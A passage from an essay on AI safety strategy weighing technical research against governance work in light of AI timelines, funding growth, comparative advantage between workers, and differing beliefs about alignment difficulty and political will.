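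By March 2026, much of the field was planning for transformative AI to arrive soon, and Ord worried in *Broad Timelines* that it might be focusing too much on that possibility. Ord's median date for transformative AI is 2038, with an 80% range of three to a hundred years away. A project that needs five years to produce results, such as founding a research field, has about a one in five chance of being too late. It is still better than a quick project if it would do more than 1.25 times as much good when finished in time. If the chance of being too late were 60%, it would have to do more than 2.5 times as much.

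Long timelines should also make donors wary of governance work that relies on particular officials. Ord points out that by 2035 the United States will be two presidential terms further on, the leading companies may be different, and China may be ahead in chips. A well-trained policy expert would still be useful, but a friendship with a current White House adviser probably wouldn't be.

A large inflow of money changes what a donor should look for. Suppose a field has 600 capable researchers, each of whom needs $500,000 a year. Funding them all takes $300 million a year. Another $300 million could raise their salaries or buy more computing power, but it couldn't add a researcher until somebody trained or recruited one. Additional money therefore becomes less valuable, and another good researcher, manager or founder becomes more valuable.

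Coefficient Giving is already close to the point where a shortage of people limits what it can usefully fund, so it has started Project Tailwind to find founders for new organisations. It thinks many people now at frontier AI companies could do more good by founding one. When people are scarce, technical research can still spend some extra money on computing power and AI agents. Governance has fewer substitutes for experienced staff, so it may reach this limit sooner.

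New money may also come with restrictions. Anthropic's public benefit fund will not support lobbying or political giving, according to Boston 25 News' *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans*. If other AI wealth carries the same restriction, more of the new money will go to technical research than to advocacy, so donors who can fund advocacy should favour it more than they otherwise would.

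### A worker

People choosing a career should consider both which kind of work they would do best and who would do the other job. A person has a comparative advantage in a kind of work if they give up less to do it than someone else would, even if that other person is better at it.

Suppose a funder has one research post and one policy post, and two people, Ana and Ben, could fill them. The figures are units of risk reduction per year:

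| | Research post | Policy post |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 10 | 9 |
| Ben | 8 | 3 |

Ana is a better researcher than Ben, and better at research than at policy. If she takes the research post and Ben takes the policy post, they achieve 13 units in total, but if they swap, they achieve 17. Ana gives up about 1.1 units of research for each unit of policy work, while Ben gives up about 2.7, so Ana has the comparative advantage in policy.

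The result depends on what happens to the post she leaves. If the funder could pay for two research posts instead, Ana and Ben should both do research, for a total of 18 units. If Ben would leave the field rather than take the research job, Ana should take it herself, because 10 units are better than 9. She therefore needs to know whether research and policy each have a strong second candidate.

In practice, how much a worker would add in either field depends on who else might apply. Green-Lowe's lobbying group had trouble partly because it lacked technical expertise, so a machine learning researcher who can explain the subject to legislators may be unusually valuable in policy, though probably not one who dislikes meetings and writes confusingly. The figures in the table would also change with experience, and a specialist who switches fields loses some time learning the new one.

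AI timelines matter to workers because many careers, such as those that begin with a doctorate or a rise through the civil service, may take five to ten years to produce results. Ord guesses that when an option like this looks best before considering timelines, it remains best about half the time afterwards. If money is growing faster than the supply of people, a capable person will more often do good by taking a job in alignment or governance than by earning a salary elsewhere and donating it.

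### How beliefs change the split

Even people with the same resources will divide them differently if they disagree about when dangerous AI will arrive, how hard alignment is, and whether governments will act. The table gives the direction in which each belief should move the split, if everything else stays the same:

| Belief | Moves the split towards | Reason | What could reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|
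| Short timelines | Governance that can act quickly | Research that has to happen in sequence may not finish without a delay | The rules would take longer to pass than the AI takes to arrive |
| Long timelines | Technical research, with more training for both fields | Foundational research has time to finish, while influence over current officials fades | Early research turns out to address the wrong kind of system |
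| Easy alignment | Technical research | Each dollar is more likely to help produce a method that developers can afford | Companies would find the method anyway, leaving misuse and careless developers as the main dangers |
| Hard alignment | Governance that slows or stops development | Researchers need more time, and an unsafe system is more likely if nobody waits | No restraint could last long enough for research to succeed |
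| Strong political will | Governance | Money and effort are more likely to produce binding rules | The rules would pass without further help, and research is too weak to use the time |
| Weak political will | Technical research | Companies can use a safety method without waiting for a law | A modest campaign could change the politics |

Political will is hard to judge because the public and the government can disagree. The National's *Anthropic commits 5% stake to 'public benefit fund' amid growing AI backlash* (2026) cites a poll in which 64% of American adults said AI was developing too fast and 8% said too slowly. Yet President Trump called anxieties about AI a "hoax" and argued that regulation would put the country at a disadvantage against China. An advocate could conclude that political will is weak, or that a campaign could organise the many voters who think AI is developing too fast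 before the next election.

Such a campaign could come too late, depending on when advanced AI arrives. Ord reads Daniel Kokotajlo's forecast as giving a 28% chance that AI matching top human experts at nearly all cognitive tasks arrives during the current presidential term, and a 35% chance that it arrives during the next. Someone who accepts those figures and thinks this president will never agree to binding rules should put more into technical work that can help within two years, such as monitoring for dangerous behaviour. They should also keep some money in governance, because the same figures imply a 72% chance that the next administration takes office before such AI arrives.
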